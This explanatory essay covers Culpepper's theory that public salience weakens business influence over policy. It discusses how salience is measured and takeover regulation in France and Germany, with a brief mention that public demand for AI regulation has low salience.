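# Quiet politics: how public attention limits business power, and whether it limits AI firms

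## What the quiet politics thesis says

Quiet politics is policy-making on subjects that most voters ignore, where organised interests settle the rules away from public view. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) used the idea to explain why companies so often get laws that suit them, and why they sometimes spend heavily and still lose. His main cases were the obscure rules on hostile takeovers (purchases of a company against the will of its managers) in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, but he meant the theory to apply to democracies in general.

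He summarized that answer in the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In other words, the associations that speak for company managers keep their outsized say over the rules on a subject only while ordinary voters don't care about it.

Few people outside boardrooms follow the rules on whether a company's board may block an unwanted buyer, even though a takeover can bring layoffs and undo bargains between managers and workers. A minister who lets the managers' association shape those rules will therefore lose few votes. No minister could let a lobby set the rate of income tax with so little political risk.

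The claim is about disproportionate influence. Companies still argue their case once the public takes notice, but Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe business then as one actor among many, perhaps a rich and loud one, that can still lose. Culpepper traced managers' advantage to their strong capacity to lobby and to deference to expertise, meaning that legislators, officials and reporters readily accept what managers say about technical matters. He did not consider campaign donations a true source of that advantage.

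### The terms

A review of the book, *Quiet politics*, quotes Culpepper's definition of political salience: an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". Voters have little time for politics, so a recession or a pandemic can make another issue less salient even if nothing about that issue has changed. Salience can also change quickly. Morgan and Ibsen recall that in March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, yet a few years later membership of the European Union was the defining issue of British politics. They conclude that no subject is quiet or noisy by nature, and that people make it so by setting agendas and mobilising. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, agreed only in part. He replied that voters in most places care about immigration, trade, executive pay and income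 tax, even if the strength of feeling rises and falls.

Quiet politics is policy-making on issues that get little public attention, often in expert committees and working groups. Noisy politics is policy-making on issues that get a lot of public attention, where parties and politicians compete for voters' approval by adjusting their positions.

Business power means the ability of firms or their associations to get rules they prefer and would not otherwise have got. Firms exercise instrumental power through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donations, campaigning and advertising. In a podcast interview with Matt Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper gave the example of Amazon, which wrote a privacy bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, who copied it and put it before the legislature. Structural power comes from the state's need for private investment,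 and a firm can have it without lobbying. Ireland built its growth on American technology companies, so Irish governments of any party had to consider what those companies wanted. Culpepper's 2011 argument relies on instrumental power, but ten years later he was urging colleagues to give structural power much more attention.

Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge a person needs to judge a rule. Complexity and quiet tend to go together, and Morgan and Ibsen think noise is less likely the more technical an issue gets, but the two are different. Climate science is complex, yet many American voters know at once where they stand on climate policy because they know where their party stands. Culpepper told Grossmann that this makes it an "easy" issue, meaning one that people answer on instinct. He took the distinction between easy and "hard" issues from the political scientists Carmines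 and Stimson. Cryptocurrency is a hard issue. More than 70% of the people whom Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee surveyed admitted to knowing little about it, and a test of the basics confirmed this. Yet the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX still made news on CNN and Fox.

### What salience is not

A voter can tell a pollster that a subject worries them and never think of it in the voting booth. Pollsters often ask about one subject at a time, whereas salience depends on how much a subject matters to voters compared with everything else. Culpepper uses the political scientist V. O. Key's term "latent opinion" for views that people hold but that more salient issues, such as immigration or tax rates, crowd out, as he told Justin Kempf (2026) in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*. In April 2026 he called AI "a classic case", saying that majorities of voters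 on the left and the right wanted regulation and that political leaders were ignoring them. On the definition above, public concern about AI was widespread but had low salience.

News coverage is a closer measure of public attention, since politicians use it as a guide to what voters have noticed. But a story can get heavy coverage for a week and drop out of the news by election day. When Kempf pressed him on this, Culpepper said that the correlation between the media's attention and the public's is "not one, but it's not zero either".

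Salience also does not track importance. In the preface to his book, Culpepper observes that the issues voters neglect often matter as much to the public interest as the sensational ones, and that voters only dimly see how these issues affect their own welfare. The concern behind the theory depends on this point, because it would hardly matter who wrote the rules on quiet issues if those issues were trivial.

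### How researchers measure it

The most common way to measure salience is a survey question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and researchers count the share who name each subject. Because most people name only one or two, the results show how important they consider an issue relative to others, as the definition of salience requires.

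It also muddles two things, as Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed. He began from a standard model of voting. A voter judges a politician by the distance, on each issue, between what the voter wants and where the politician stands, and each distance counts in proportion to a weight. The weights add up to one, and an issue's weight is its importance to that voter. Whether the issue is a problem is a separate matter: that depends on the gap between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting. An "important problem" is the product of the two:

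important problem = weight × gap

The voter names the issue with the largest product of weight and gap. Suppose schools have a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 1, while inflation has a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 4. The products are 0.5 and 0.8, so this voter answers "inflation", even though schools matter more than twice as much to them.

In American data from 1973 to 2000, most of the movement in answers came from the gaps. Wlezien used two rough indicators, one for the state of the economy and one for how much Americans disliked Russia. Together they accounted for just over 73% of the variation in answers about the economy, just under 60% in answers about foreign affairs, and about 68% in answers about everything else. An issue's score can therefore climb because things have gone well elsewhere. Changes in importance can explain, at most, the remaining variation. Asking about the most important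 "issue" instead of the most important "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, got strikingly similar answers with both wordings and judged that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

Few people name global or future dangers when asked Gallup's standard question. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a September 2009 experiment that randomly assigned about 900 American adults to one of four versions of the question. With the usual wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. In another group, asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody stopped it, 10% named the economy and 25% named the environment, more than any other subject. A score near zero on Gallup's question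 is therefore poor evidence that people are indifferent to a distant risk. It may still be decent evidence about salience in Culpepper's sense, which depends on what politicians expect voters to act on now.

The percentages also depend on how researchers sort the answers. Yeager and colleagues put everything about the economy and jobs into one category. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted separate terms in US surveys from 2023 to 2025, and only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents gave even the most frequent one, "inflation". A figure of 2 or 3% means little without the figures for other issues in the same poll. Some surveys instead ask people how much a given issue matters to them personally, but Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), point out that a respondent can call every issue very important.

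Polls often don't exist for obscure rules or earlier decades, so researchers count newspaper articles instead, on the grounds that politicians read the papers too. A post on Good Authority repeats an example from Culpepper's book about the Seventeenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gave voters the direct election of senators. Contemporaries saw the amendment as a way to loosen big business's hold on the Senate. It failed in the Senate in 1902 and passed there in 1911. In 1906, *Cosmopolitan*, then a muckraking magazine, ran a series called "The Treason of the Senate". The economist Alexander Dyck and his colleagues compared how the same senators voted each time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the magazine's diffusion made a senator 31 percentage points more likely to switch from no to yes.

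Article counts have limits too. They record what editors printed but don't show who read it or cared. Editors also favor subjects their audience already follows, so coverage may be a result of salience as much as a cause. A hundred articles in the financial press may reflect only the interest of investors. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, faced the same difficulty with the US Supreme Court, whose justices no one can poll, and warned that the proxies researchers use for salience have many problems.

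### Why getting one's way does not prove power

Power is harder to observe than attention because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Many researchers measure preference attainment instead, comparing what each group wanted with the rule that resulted. An article on Good Authority reports this comparison for 98 US policy issues, each followed for four more years. When they faced opposition, business groups and citizen groups succeeded equally often.

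Such scores depend on the starting point. Suppose an industry wants to keep its fee at 2 euros, but the ministry proposes 10 and parliament settles on 7. The industry has gained 3 euros compared with the proposal but lost 5 compared with the fallback, the fee that would have stayed in force without a new law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that findings about success depend on whether the researcher takes the fallback into account.

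A more serious problem is that a company can get what it wants through luck. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of power as the ability to "change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction one desires. A company that wants low taxes in a country whose voters also want them will get the highest score for attainment but may have changed nothing. The industry with the 7-euro fee, however, could be very powerful if the fee would have been 10 euros without its lobbying.

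Some groups reach their goals with hardly any effort. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, including some whose organisations lobbied little or not at all. Their success might come from luck or from structural power, and an attainment score does not show which. One remedy is to compare several measures. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 Swiss energy policy stakeholders to compare groups' preference attainment with their own and others' views of their influence. Culpepper instead reconstructed how each decision came about, partly from interviews with the people involved. His method gets closer to the "otherwise" in Barry's definition but covers only a few cases.

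### Between two rival views

Culpepper places his argument between two accounts of who governs the economy in a democracy. Torben Iversen and David Soskice, in *Democracy and Prosperity*, argue that decisive voters set economic policy and that business is weak in advanced capitalism. Culpepper connects this view with median voter reasoning, in which voters line up from left to right and a party needs the voter in the middle to win, so one person, one vote offsets the influence of money. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in their work on "winner-take-all politics", argue by contrast that concentrated wealth brings political power, which makes the wealthy even richer.

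Culpepper accepts part of each rival view. Voters can discipline governments, but their limited attention reaches only a few of the issues that matter for running an economy. Groups have unequal resources and use what they have, but the weaker side can win where it draws public concern to the fight. The descriptions of the rival views are Culpepper's own and are ungenerous. He calls the choice one between a "capitalist fairy tale" and a "capitalist dystopia", though the two views do lead to different expectations.

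| View, as Culpepper presents it | Issue that few voters follow | Issue that many voters follow |
|---|---|---|
| Iversen and Soskice | Decisive voters prevail | Decisive voters prevail |
| Hacker and Pierson | Concentrated wealth prevails | Concentrated wealth prevails |
| Culpepper | Organised managers usually prevail | Managers lose their special advantage and may lose the fight |

### What would count against the thesis

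The strongest evidence against the thesis would be issues on which public attention rose sharply but a united business community kept getting the same rules as before. One such case would prove little, because the thesis claims only that attention makes business less likely to win, and Morgan and Ibsen list assets that business keeps even when attention is high, including money, friendly parties and a sympathetic press. Many such cases would favour Hacker and Pierson.

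Evidence from issues that voters ignore could also count against the thesis. In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, another chapter of the book, Culpepper expects parties of both left and right to defer to managers on corporate control as long as voters are not paying attention. He would be wrong if united managers regularly lost under those conditions, or if the rules changed with the party in office. Defeats are weaker evidence when businesses are divided, because some firms win whatever the outcome.

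Even if business consistently loses on issues that draw public attention, the attention may not be the cause. A bank crash fills the newspapers, but it also persuades regulators that the old rules were bad, and they might have tightened those rules even if no voters were watching. Showing that attention made the difference requires cases or experiments in which attention changed and the underlying facts did not.

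The thesis can also become impossible to disprove. If researchers call an issue noisy because business lost and quiet because business won, they will never find a counterexample, so they need to measure salience using evidence from before the decision. Their findings may also depend on when they judge the outcome. Legislators may pass a strict law while the public is watching and leave the details to officials, who write them after public attention has faded. Researchers who look only at the vote will then record a defeat for business, even if the final rules favor it.

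## Why public attention should weaken business

Culpepper credits managers with two advantages, lobbying capacity and deference to their expertise, that depend on voters not paying attention. Managers also often sit on the committees that draft rules, and this advantage depends on the same inattention.

### How managers' advantages work, and how they fade

Lobbying capacity is the ability to follow a rule from its first draft to its final wording. A large business association can pay people to do that for years, while the workers or small shareholders affected by the rule mostly don't know that anyone is drafting it, so the official in charge may hear only one side. Once voters notice, rival politicians can win votes by taking up the issue, and officials start to hear from others. Managers then have to find allies among other groups and persuade the public, and private contacts in a ministry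 help little with either.

Most legislators won't spend weeks learning company law for a vote that no constituent will ask about, so they defer to people who know the subject. Reporters do much the same, and Culpepper adds that they value businesspeople for a juicy quote as well as expertise. Managers can therefore shape how others understand a problem before anyone proposes a solution.

According to the review *Quiet politics*, when a dull subject suddenly becomes important to the public, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest did in the Enron scandal, business journalists find it worthwhile to learn the technical details. Parties and legislative committees also take an interest. Managers still know more than most of their critics, but politicians now have a reason to check managers' claims. Siding with companies also becomes riskier. Morgan and Ibsen note that an accusation of favouring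 business can turn into one of corruption.

Committee seats matter because the members choose which options a minister sees. Culpepper's examples include Britain's Cadbury Committee, where senior managers helped write a code of best practice for companies like their own, and the similar Peters Committee in the Netherlands. Firms appoint many of the experts on such bodies, and some are managers themselves. Culpepper argues that nobody is likely to challenge the resulting bias toward business on a quiet issue unless businesses disagree with one another.

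Legislators also seem to delegate more decisions when the public pays little attention. Lavertu (2013) found that, by one measure, significant US statutes from 1947 to 1992 had 48% more provisions delegating authority to executive agencies when they dealt with low-attention issues. This fits the idea that legislators keep control of the subjects voters follow. However, delegating to an agency is different from delegating to a committee of managers. Lavertu also compared different kinds of issue, so Congress might not have delegated less on a given issue if the public had cared more about it.

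All of this requires politicians to believe that voters are watching, and Culpepper treats the news media as the link between the two. Even news companies that are big corporations want scoops, so they have a reason to expose deals that other corporations would rather hide. The link weakens when people no longer get the same news. Outlets with different partisan audiences often cover different stories, so one party's voters may hear little about a scandal that gets heavy coverage in the other party's preferred outlets.

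### Widening the fight

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made attention central to his account of politics in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), half a century before Culpepper. He compared political conflict to a street fight that draws a crowd, which can decide the result by joining in. The winning side wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side has a reason to call in the bystanders. Because the strongest companies tend to win private fights, Schattschneider valued democratic government as a way for the weaker side to bring more people in.

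*From Quiet to Noisy Politics* (Mach, David and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Swiss left and trade unions tried to use public attention against business for much of the twentieth century. They were a permanent minority in parliament, so they used popular initiatives, which put a proposal to a national vote, to draw attention to their main economic demands. Voters sided with business and rejected every one of these initiatives, including those on taxing wealth, giving workers a say in running companies and ending bank secrecy. Yet the government often responded with a milder proposal of its own, so the left still won some concessions.

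Morgan and Ibsen's view that people make issues salient follows the same logic. Groups that lose from a private bargain try to make it public, and a scandal or an economic crisis can give them the opportunity. Governments can also choose which issues get public attention. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán fought publicly over culture and immigration while his government's arrangements with foreign manufacturers drew little notice.

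If people deliberately make issues salient, the link between salience and business defeats is harder to interpret. Campaigners who choose which rules to publicise will pick those on which they expect public sympathy. Business would then lose more often on salient issues partly because its opponents had publicised the ones it was likely to lose.

### How unorganised voters come to count

Voters can influence policy without taking part in the dispute over it. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) derives this from a model in which legislators want to be re-elected and need both votes and campaign money. Organised groups offer contributions in return for policies that make them richer, while voters offer votes in return for policies close to their preferences. Each legislator has a "supply price" for a policy, roughly what a group must offer to get the legislator to work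 for it. This price depends on how much the legislator can achieve, for example through a seat on the relevant committee, and on what voters at home think of the policy.

Suppose a chemical company wants permission to put more waste into a river. A legislator whose constituents drink from the river would need a very large contribution to make up for the lost votes. A legislator from a distant district, where nobody has a view on the matter, would need much less, so the company will go there instead. Denzau and Munger predict that groups will generally seek out legislators whose voters are indifferent. They conclude that voters who do have preferences are in effect represented even if they never organise.

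This protection fails if voters everywhere are indifferent, because every legislator is then cheap to influence. Culpepper calls this situation quiet politics, although he thinks managers get their way more through expertise than through contributions. The argument applies to both, because a legislator who expects to lose votes over a rule will take more money or advice to persuade.

### A simple model

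The trade-off can be written as a small model, given here only as an illustration with invented numbers. A legislator picks a rule x on a scale from 0, the public's ideal, to 1, the firm's ideal. The share of voters paying attention is s, the weight of their votes is v, and the firm's pull on the legislator is b. The legislator chooses the x that minimises

s·v·x² + b(1 − x)²

The first term is the cost of displeasing attentive voters, and the second is the cost of displeasing the firm. Squaring the distances makes a large departure from either side's ideal much more costly than a small one, so the legislator compromises. The total is lowest where its derivative, 2svx − 2b(1 − x), equals zero, which gives

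x = b / (b + sv)

Suppose b is 1 and v is 9. If 2% of voters are paying attention, sv is 0.18 and x is 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which is close to what the firm wants. If half are paying attention, sv is 4.5 and x falls to 1/5.5, or about 0.18. The firm has as much pull as before, but attentive voters now outweigh it. To get x back to 0.85, the firm would need 25 times as much pull, because 25 times as many voters are paying attention.

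The model keeps the firm's pull, b, fixed, whereas Culpepper expects deference to fade as attention rises. If b also halved, x would be 0.10 with half the voters watching. Structural power may be more durable, because public attention does not remove a legislator's fear that a factory will close.

The firm can also try to change what the public wants. If it moves the public's ideal from 0 to m, the first term becomes s·v·(x − m)² and the result is

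x = (b + svm) / (b + sv)

| Share of voters attending (s) | x if the public's ideal is 0 | x if the public's ideal is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Attention hurts business only while the public disagrees with business. If the firm wins the public over completely, m is 1 and x is 1 at every level of attention.

Persuading the public also helps a firm far more on a noisy issue. Moving the public's ideal from 0 to 0.6 gains the firm only 0.09 when 2% of voters are watching, but 0.49 when half are. A firm with a limited budget would do best to lobby officials on quiet issues and save its advertising for noisy ones.

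Public persuasion can fail, however. Before the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, businesses that supported membership warned that leaving would cause economic losses. Supporters of leaving dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear", and newspapers on their side worked hard to undermine them. Morgan and Ibsen stress that business was also divided. The manufacturers JCB and Dyson, which prioritised markets outside the union, supported leaving. The model's single b, pulling in one direction, therefore does not describe British business in 2016.

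### When the public is divided

A firm can do well by winning over only part of the public. Suppose half of the attentive voters want 0 and the other half want 1. Their average ideal is 0.5, and if half of all voters are paying attention, x is 0.59. The firm does more than three times as well as it would if all the attentive voters wanted 0.

Busemeyer, Garritzmann and Neimanns (2020) build this distinction into their account of public opinion in *Theoretical Framework*, a chapter of their book on education reform. They use "loud politics" for issues that are salient and on which people's attitudes are coherent, and expect public opinion to matter most there. They use "loud but noisy politics" for issues that are salient but on which attitudes conflict, and expect a contest between parties. Interest groups have strong influence when salience is low. Culpepper's noisy politics covers both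 types of salient issue.

German education policy has examples of all three. Public opinion strongly influenced reforms of academic upper secondary schooling, on which people largely agreed. Parties fought over how to organise secondary schools, and interest groups dominated vocational training. Garritzmann extended the scheme to other social investment reforms in *Loud, Noisy, or Quiet Politics*, using a survey in eight Western European countries and case histories of policy changes. There too, the influence of the public, parties and interest groups depended on salience and on how far people agreed.

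Public agreement can be shallow. In a post for LSE, Garritzmann notes that large majorities regularly call for more spending on education, and asks whether they still do when told it would mean higher taxes, more public debt or cuts elsewhere. A company that opposes a popular rule can likewise draw attention to the rule's trade-offs. If that splits the public, the parties decide, and the company needs only the governing party on its side. The result may then be a compromise or whatever the governing party prefers, and the averaging in the model leaves out the second possibility.

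### Where the rules are made

Attention also affects which institution makes the decision. Culpepper crossed salience with the formality of the rules: whether they are made through formal state institutions, or through informal codes and agreements among private organisations. Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network*, adapt his four arenas to Denmark, where they prefer to distinguish parliamentary from extra-parliamentary decisions because private bargaining there is itself highly formal. In Culpepper's original terms the arenas are:

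| | Formal institutions | Informal institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Partisan contestation | Social partner bargaining |
| **Low salience** | Bureaucratic network negotiation | Private interest governance |

Welfare and immigration policy are usually decided through partisan contestation, where business is weakest. In social partner bargaining, employers' associations negotiate with unions, which can attract wide attention when a strike threatens. In bureaucratic network negotiation, organised groups work out the details with officials. Business is strongest in private interest governance because companies write the rules themselves, without having to go through a regulator.

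Swiss companies used that last arena to keep out foreign buyers. The law allowed them to issue registered shares and restrict who could acquire them, but a 1957 ruling by the country's supreme court threatened this system. The banks and the largest firms feared government intervention or a public debate, so in 1961 they made a "gentlemen's agreement" among themselves on the transfer of such shares. Two years later Gerhard Winterberger, the director of the main business federation, explained its general approach: "Our influence in Bern is larger when we stay discreetly in the background." Mach and colleagues think the agreement also depended on the unity of Swiss business, which they add to Culpepper's scheme as a third condition.

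In 1986, the political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by salience and complexity. This gave four kinds of politics, and he named each after the place where it typically happens.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

Board room politics is closest to Culpepper's quiet politics because few people care about the issue, and few could judge it if they did. Operating room politics is the harder case for his thesis. Voters care a great deal about the result but, like the family of a patient in surgery, have to rely on specialists for the details. Attention gives politicians a reason to question what managers tell them, but not the knowledge to do it well. How much power business loses may therefore depend on whether politicians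 can find experts who don't work for business.

### Unions and officials can gain from quiet too

This mechanism can also apply to groups other than companies. Dansk Metal, the Danish metalworkers' union, has a long-standing alliance with Dansk Industri (DI), the confederation that represents the country's exporting manufacturers. They share an interest in wage restraint, skilled workers and public money for research.

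Ibsen and colleagues mapped almost 5,000 boards, councils and commissions on which powerful Danes sat in 2013, with about 38,000 people in total. The most central person in the network was Thorkild E. Jensen, president of Dansk Metal, a union with about 116,000 members. Dennis Kristensen ranked 205th, although his union, FOA, had roughly 193,000 members, mostly in public health and social care. Kristensen sought influence through the news instead, and 1,006 stories mentioned him in 2012, compared with 310 for Jensen. When Jensen retired, his successor became the most central person in the network, so the position evidently came with the job.

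The alliance got its way on vocational training, a subject that rarely excites voters. A committee of unions, employers, officials and school representatives began work on a reform in 2012. The national confederations of unions and employers were ready to accept the ministry's plan, but Dansk Metal and DI thought it did too little to attract better students. Under pressure from these two groups, the confederations proposed minimum grades in Danish and mathematics. Left-wing parties, including the governing Social Democrats, worried that this would shut out weaker students, yet the government's August 2013 proposal closely followed the confederations' proposals. Only one party in parliament opposed it.

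A more visible deal collapsed in 2012. The government wanted unions and employers to help find 15 billion kroner, and Dansk Metal's leaders had privately accepted longer working hours as one of several ways to do so. But the Social Democrats and their allies had already campaigned on the idea that Danes could save the economy by working 12 more minutes a day. The slogan focused attention on the least popular part of the package. Members threatened to leave the union, its governing board threatened a veto, and Dansk Metal pulled out. The finance minister then cancelled the agreement.

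Ibsen and colleagues conclude that the alliance succeeds most when public attention is low. However, the two deals also affected different people. Dansk Metal's own members would have worked the longer hours, while the grade requirement affected teenagers who had no vote in the union. The alliance could also succeed despite public attention. In 2017 building workers campaigned against a wage settlement under the slogan "No Thanks to 42 hours", but 56.5% of the union members who voted still accepted it, down from 77.3% for the previous settlement.

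The union's success in private also depended on business. When the researchers removed Jensen's ties to DI's directors, his score as a link between other people in the network fell by 14%. Removing the equivalent ties from DI's chief executive lowered his by only 2%. Dansk Metal had a privileged position but was the junior partner, and the Danish cases don't show a union beating united employers on a quiet issue.

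*Policy Design Below the Political Radar* (Simstich, 2025) contrasts the quiet politics view with research on bureaucracies, which holds that officials' specialist knowledge also gives them the most power when an issue gets little public attention, and can help them withstand business. A ministry with its own experts in company law has less need to ask managers what a takeover rule should contain. If that research is right, managers' advantage on quiet issues should be smallest where the state has its own experts.

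## Takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan

In the 1990s, managers' preferences for takeover rules varied across the four countries Culpepper studied. If managers decide issues that get little public attention, each country's rules should have matched its managers' preferences, whichever party governed.

### Why hostile takeovers matter

In a friendly merger, two boards agree on a price and recommend it to their shareholders. A hostile bidder bypasses the other company's board and offers to buy the shares directly from their owners. Callaghan and Höpner (2005) point out in *European Integration and the Clash of Capitalisms* that employees have some room to take part in talks over a friendly merger. In a hostile bid, neither the employees nor their managers have a say in the final decision.

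Managers may also lose their jobs, and some economists consider this the purpose of takeovers. In 1965 Henry Manne argued that bad management pushes down a company's share price until an outsider can buy the company cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the recovery. The threat of a takeover should make other managers work harder for shareholders. Culpepper (2012), in *Patient Capital and Markets for Corporate Control*, calls this an active market for corporate control, where control means the power to replace a company's senior managers. Patient capital prevents such a market from developing, because it consists of shares that friendly owners, such as banks and business partners, hold for the long term and will not sell to a hostile bidder.

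The evidence for Manne's theory is mixed. *An Emerging Market for Corporate Control* (Höpner and Jackson 2001) cites American and British studies in which the targets of bids had not performed worse than other companies. In Britain, the risk of a takeover had little effect on productivity, but it lowered investment and raised dividends.

Höpner and Jackson also explain what workers stand to lose, using averages for 20 large German and 19 large British industrial companies:

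| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share price relative to earnings | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Dividend yield | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 9.4% | 19.2% |
| Market value relative to sales | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| Employees | 138,072 | 60,676 |

A shareholder's dividend yield depends on two ratios:

dividend yield = (earnings / share price) × (dividends / earnings)

German companies earned much less on their sales, but their shares were much cheaper, so investors got about the same return on each euro. The companies could therefore employ more people and pay workers a larger share of what the companies produced without driving investors away.

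An open takeover market would upset this balance. Suppose a company earns €100 million a year and the stock market values it at 18 times its earnings, or €1.8 billion. If a buyer doubled the profit by cutting jobs and wages, the company would be worth €3.6 billion at the same multiple. The buyer could therefore pay shareholders far more than the current price and still profit, mostly from what workers lose.

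Hostile takeover bids were common only in the United States and Britain. Between 1988 and 2003, bidders announced 478 in the United States and 273 in Britain, compared with 19 in France, seven in Germany and three in Japan. Armour, Jacobs and Milhaupt (2011), in *The Evolution of Hostile Takeover Regimes in Developed and Emerging Markets*, cite Culpepper's count for 19 countries from 1990 to 2007. The median country had six hostile attempts, two completed hostile takeovers and 321 completed friendly mergers.

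The rules explain only part of this. A hostile bid can succeed only if many small shareholders own the company, and 57 of the 100 largest German firms had a majority owner in 1998. Höpner and Jackson judged only 23 of the 100 to be highly vulnerable. Bidders in Germany could also buy large blocks of shares from a few existing owners. The economists Tim Jenkinson and Alexander Ljungqvist found 17 hostile cases of this kind between 1988 and 1996, and the target fought off the buyer in only three. German managers were therefore less safe than they appear from the count of seven bids alone.

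### France: managers open the market themselves

In the 1990s, many large French companies decided to grow by buying other companies, at home and abroad. Their managers came to see takeovers as useful and gave up the strategic shareholdings through which French firms had protected one another. Culpepper (2012) emphasises in *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany* that these arrangements were informal, so managers could end them without asking parliament. Managers who favoured free markets also took control of the employers' organisations, which then lobbied for laws that supported open takeovers.

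In 2005, amid rumours that the American company PepsiCo would bid for the French food group Danone, Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin publicly called for "economic patriotism". But French managers had already sold many of the shares that used to keep bidders out, and he could not make them buy the shares back by appealing to patriotism.

France is the most useful of the four cases because managers there wanted change and got it. When managers defend an existing rule and it survives, inertia may explain the result just as well as their influence does.

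If the free-market managers in France had to take over the employers' organisations, other managers presumably disagreed with them. Treating the winning side's preferences as those of "managers" makes it partly true by definition that managers won. The French state also kept some protection against takeovers. It could veto large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf Aquitaine until the European Court of Justice ruled against this in 2002. When European governments negotiated takeover law in 2003, France refused to give up the double votes that some French companies granted to certain shareholders.

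### Germany: a famous defeat and a protective law

For a long time, German managers could protect one another from takeovers without help from parliament. In 1990 the Italian tyre maker Pirelli approached its German rival Continental about a merger. Continental's statutes capped any shareholder's votes at 5%. Gordon (2003) recounts in *An International Relations Perspective on the Convergence of Corporate Governance* that Deutsche Bank's investment arm gathered a group of companies, including Allianz, BMW, Daimler-Benz and Volkswagen, that together held enough shares to block the merger. Pirelli gave up in 1993.

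Managers lost one of these defences in 1998, when parliament banned voting caps over their objections. Supervisory boards, which oversee the managers of German companies, had failed to notice trouble at several well-known firms. In 1996 the government had also advertised heavily to sell Deutsche Telekom shares to ordinary Germans, and Gordon thinks this turned the protection of small shareholders into "a populist cry". On Gordon's account, managers lost once the public became interested, as Culpepper would expect. But the government also hoped that better protection for buyers would raise the price of the Telekom shares it still owned.

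Public attention could help the managers of a target company too. In March 1997 the steelmaker Krupp launched a hostile bid for its larger rival Thyssen, with financing from Deutsche Bank and Dresdner Bank. Chancellor Helmut Kohl expressed "deep concern", and 30,000 steelworkers planned to demonstrate outside Deutsche Bank's headquarters. Krupp dropped the bid the night before the demonstration. By August the two companies were discussing a full merger, and their supervisory boards approved it early in 1998, although nearly all the employee representatives voted against it. *Mergers and Acquisitions in Germany* (Schmid and Wahrenburg 2003) reports that the public had largely stopped paying attention by then. Thyssen's managers had also changed their minds, so the drop in attention was not the only thing that made the merger possible.

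#### Mannesmann

Mannesmann was a century-old engineering group in Düsseldorf that had become one of Europe's largest mobile phone operators. In October 1999 it agreed to buy Orange, a British competitor of Vodafone. Vodafone responded by offering to buy Mannesmann, and when the board refused, Vodafone appealed directly to the shareholders.

For three months the companies fought in full-page newspaper advertisements. Mannesmann showed a baby with the caption "It has a lot planned", and Vodafone replied with a picture of a nursing mother. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder warned that hostile takeovers destroy a company's culture. But Mannesmann's chief executive, Klaus Esser, did not want political help. He argued only that shareholders would do better under his strategy, and never disputed their right to decide.

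Foreign investors held about 60% of the shares, and no German bank had a stake large enough to rescue the company. Esser had hoped for a merger with the French group Vivendi, but Vivendi sided with Vodafone. On 3 February 2000 he accepted an improved offer worth about $180 billion. The employee representatives on the supervisory board also voted for it, relying on promises about the company's future. Vodafone soon broke some of them, selling the engineering and car parts businesses to Bosch and Siemens instead of listing them as an independent company.

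Few business stories have ever received so much attention in Germany, but the public could not affect the result because the country had only a voluntary takeover code and the decision belonged to the shareholders. In Culpepper's account, public attention limits business power when politicians fear losing votes, and here politicians had nothing to decide until the fight moved to legislation.

#### The European directive

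The European Commission had sought common takeover rules since the 1970s. Under the neutrality rule in the version that nearly passed, once a bid was public, the target's board needed shareholders' approval for any action to defeat it, other than looking for a rival bidder. Germany supported the draft when ministers reached a political agreement in June 1999. Britain and Spain then spent a year arguing over who would supervise bids in Gibraltar, and by the time they settled this, Vodafone had bought Mannesmann.

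German managers and unions now lobbied against the neutrality rule. Gordon singles out Ferdinand Piëch, the head of Volkswagen, as especially effective. Höpner and Jackson also mention BASF's finance director and the leader of the chemical workers' union. Schröder's government withdrew its support shortly before the European Parliament voted on 4 July 2001. The vote was tied at 273 to 273, with 22 abstentions, so the directive failed. Only 1% of the German members supported it.

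European governments finally adopted a directive in December 2003, which let each country decide whether to apply the neutrality rule. Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner responsible, said the directive was "not worth the paper it is written on".

#### The German takeover law

The German government was preparing its own takeover law at the same time. Its early drafts also required boards to stay neutral, which companies and unions criticised. After the directive failed, a new draft let shareholders authorise defences up to 18 months in advance if 75% of the votes were in favour. In November 2001 a committee draft added a much bigger exception, which let managers take defensive measures with the supervisory board's approval and no shareholder vote. The law took effect on 1 January 2002.

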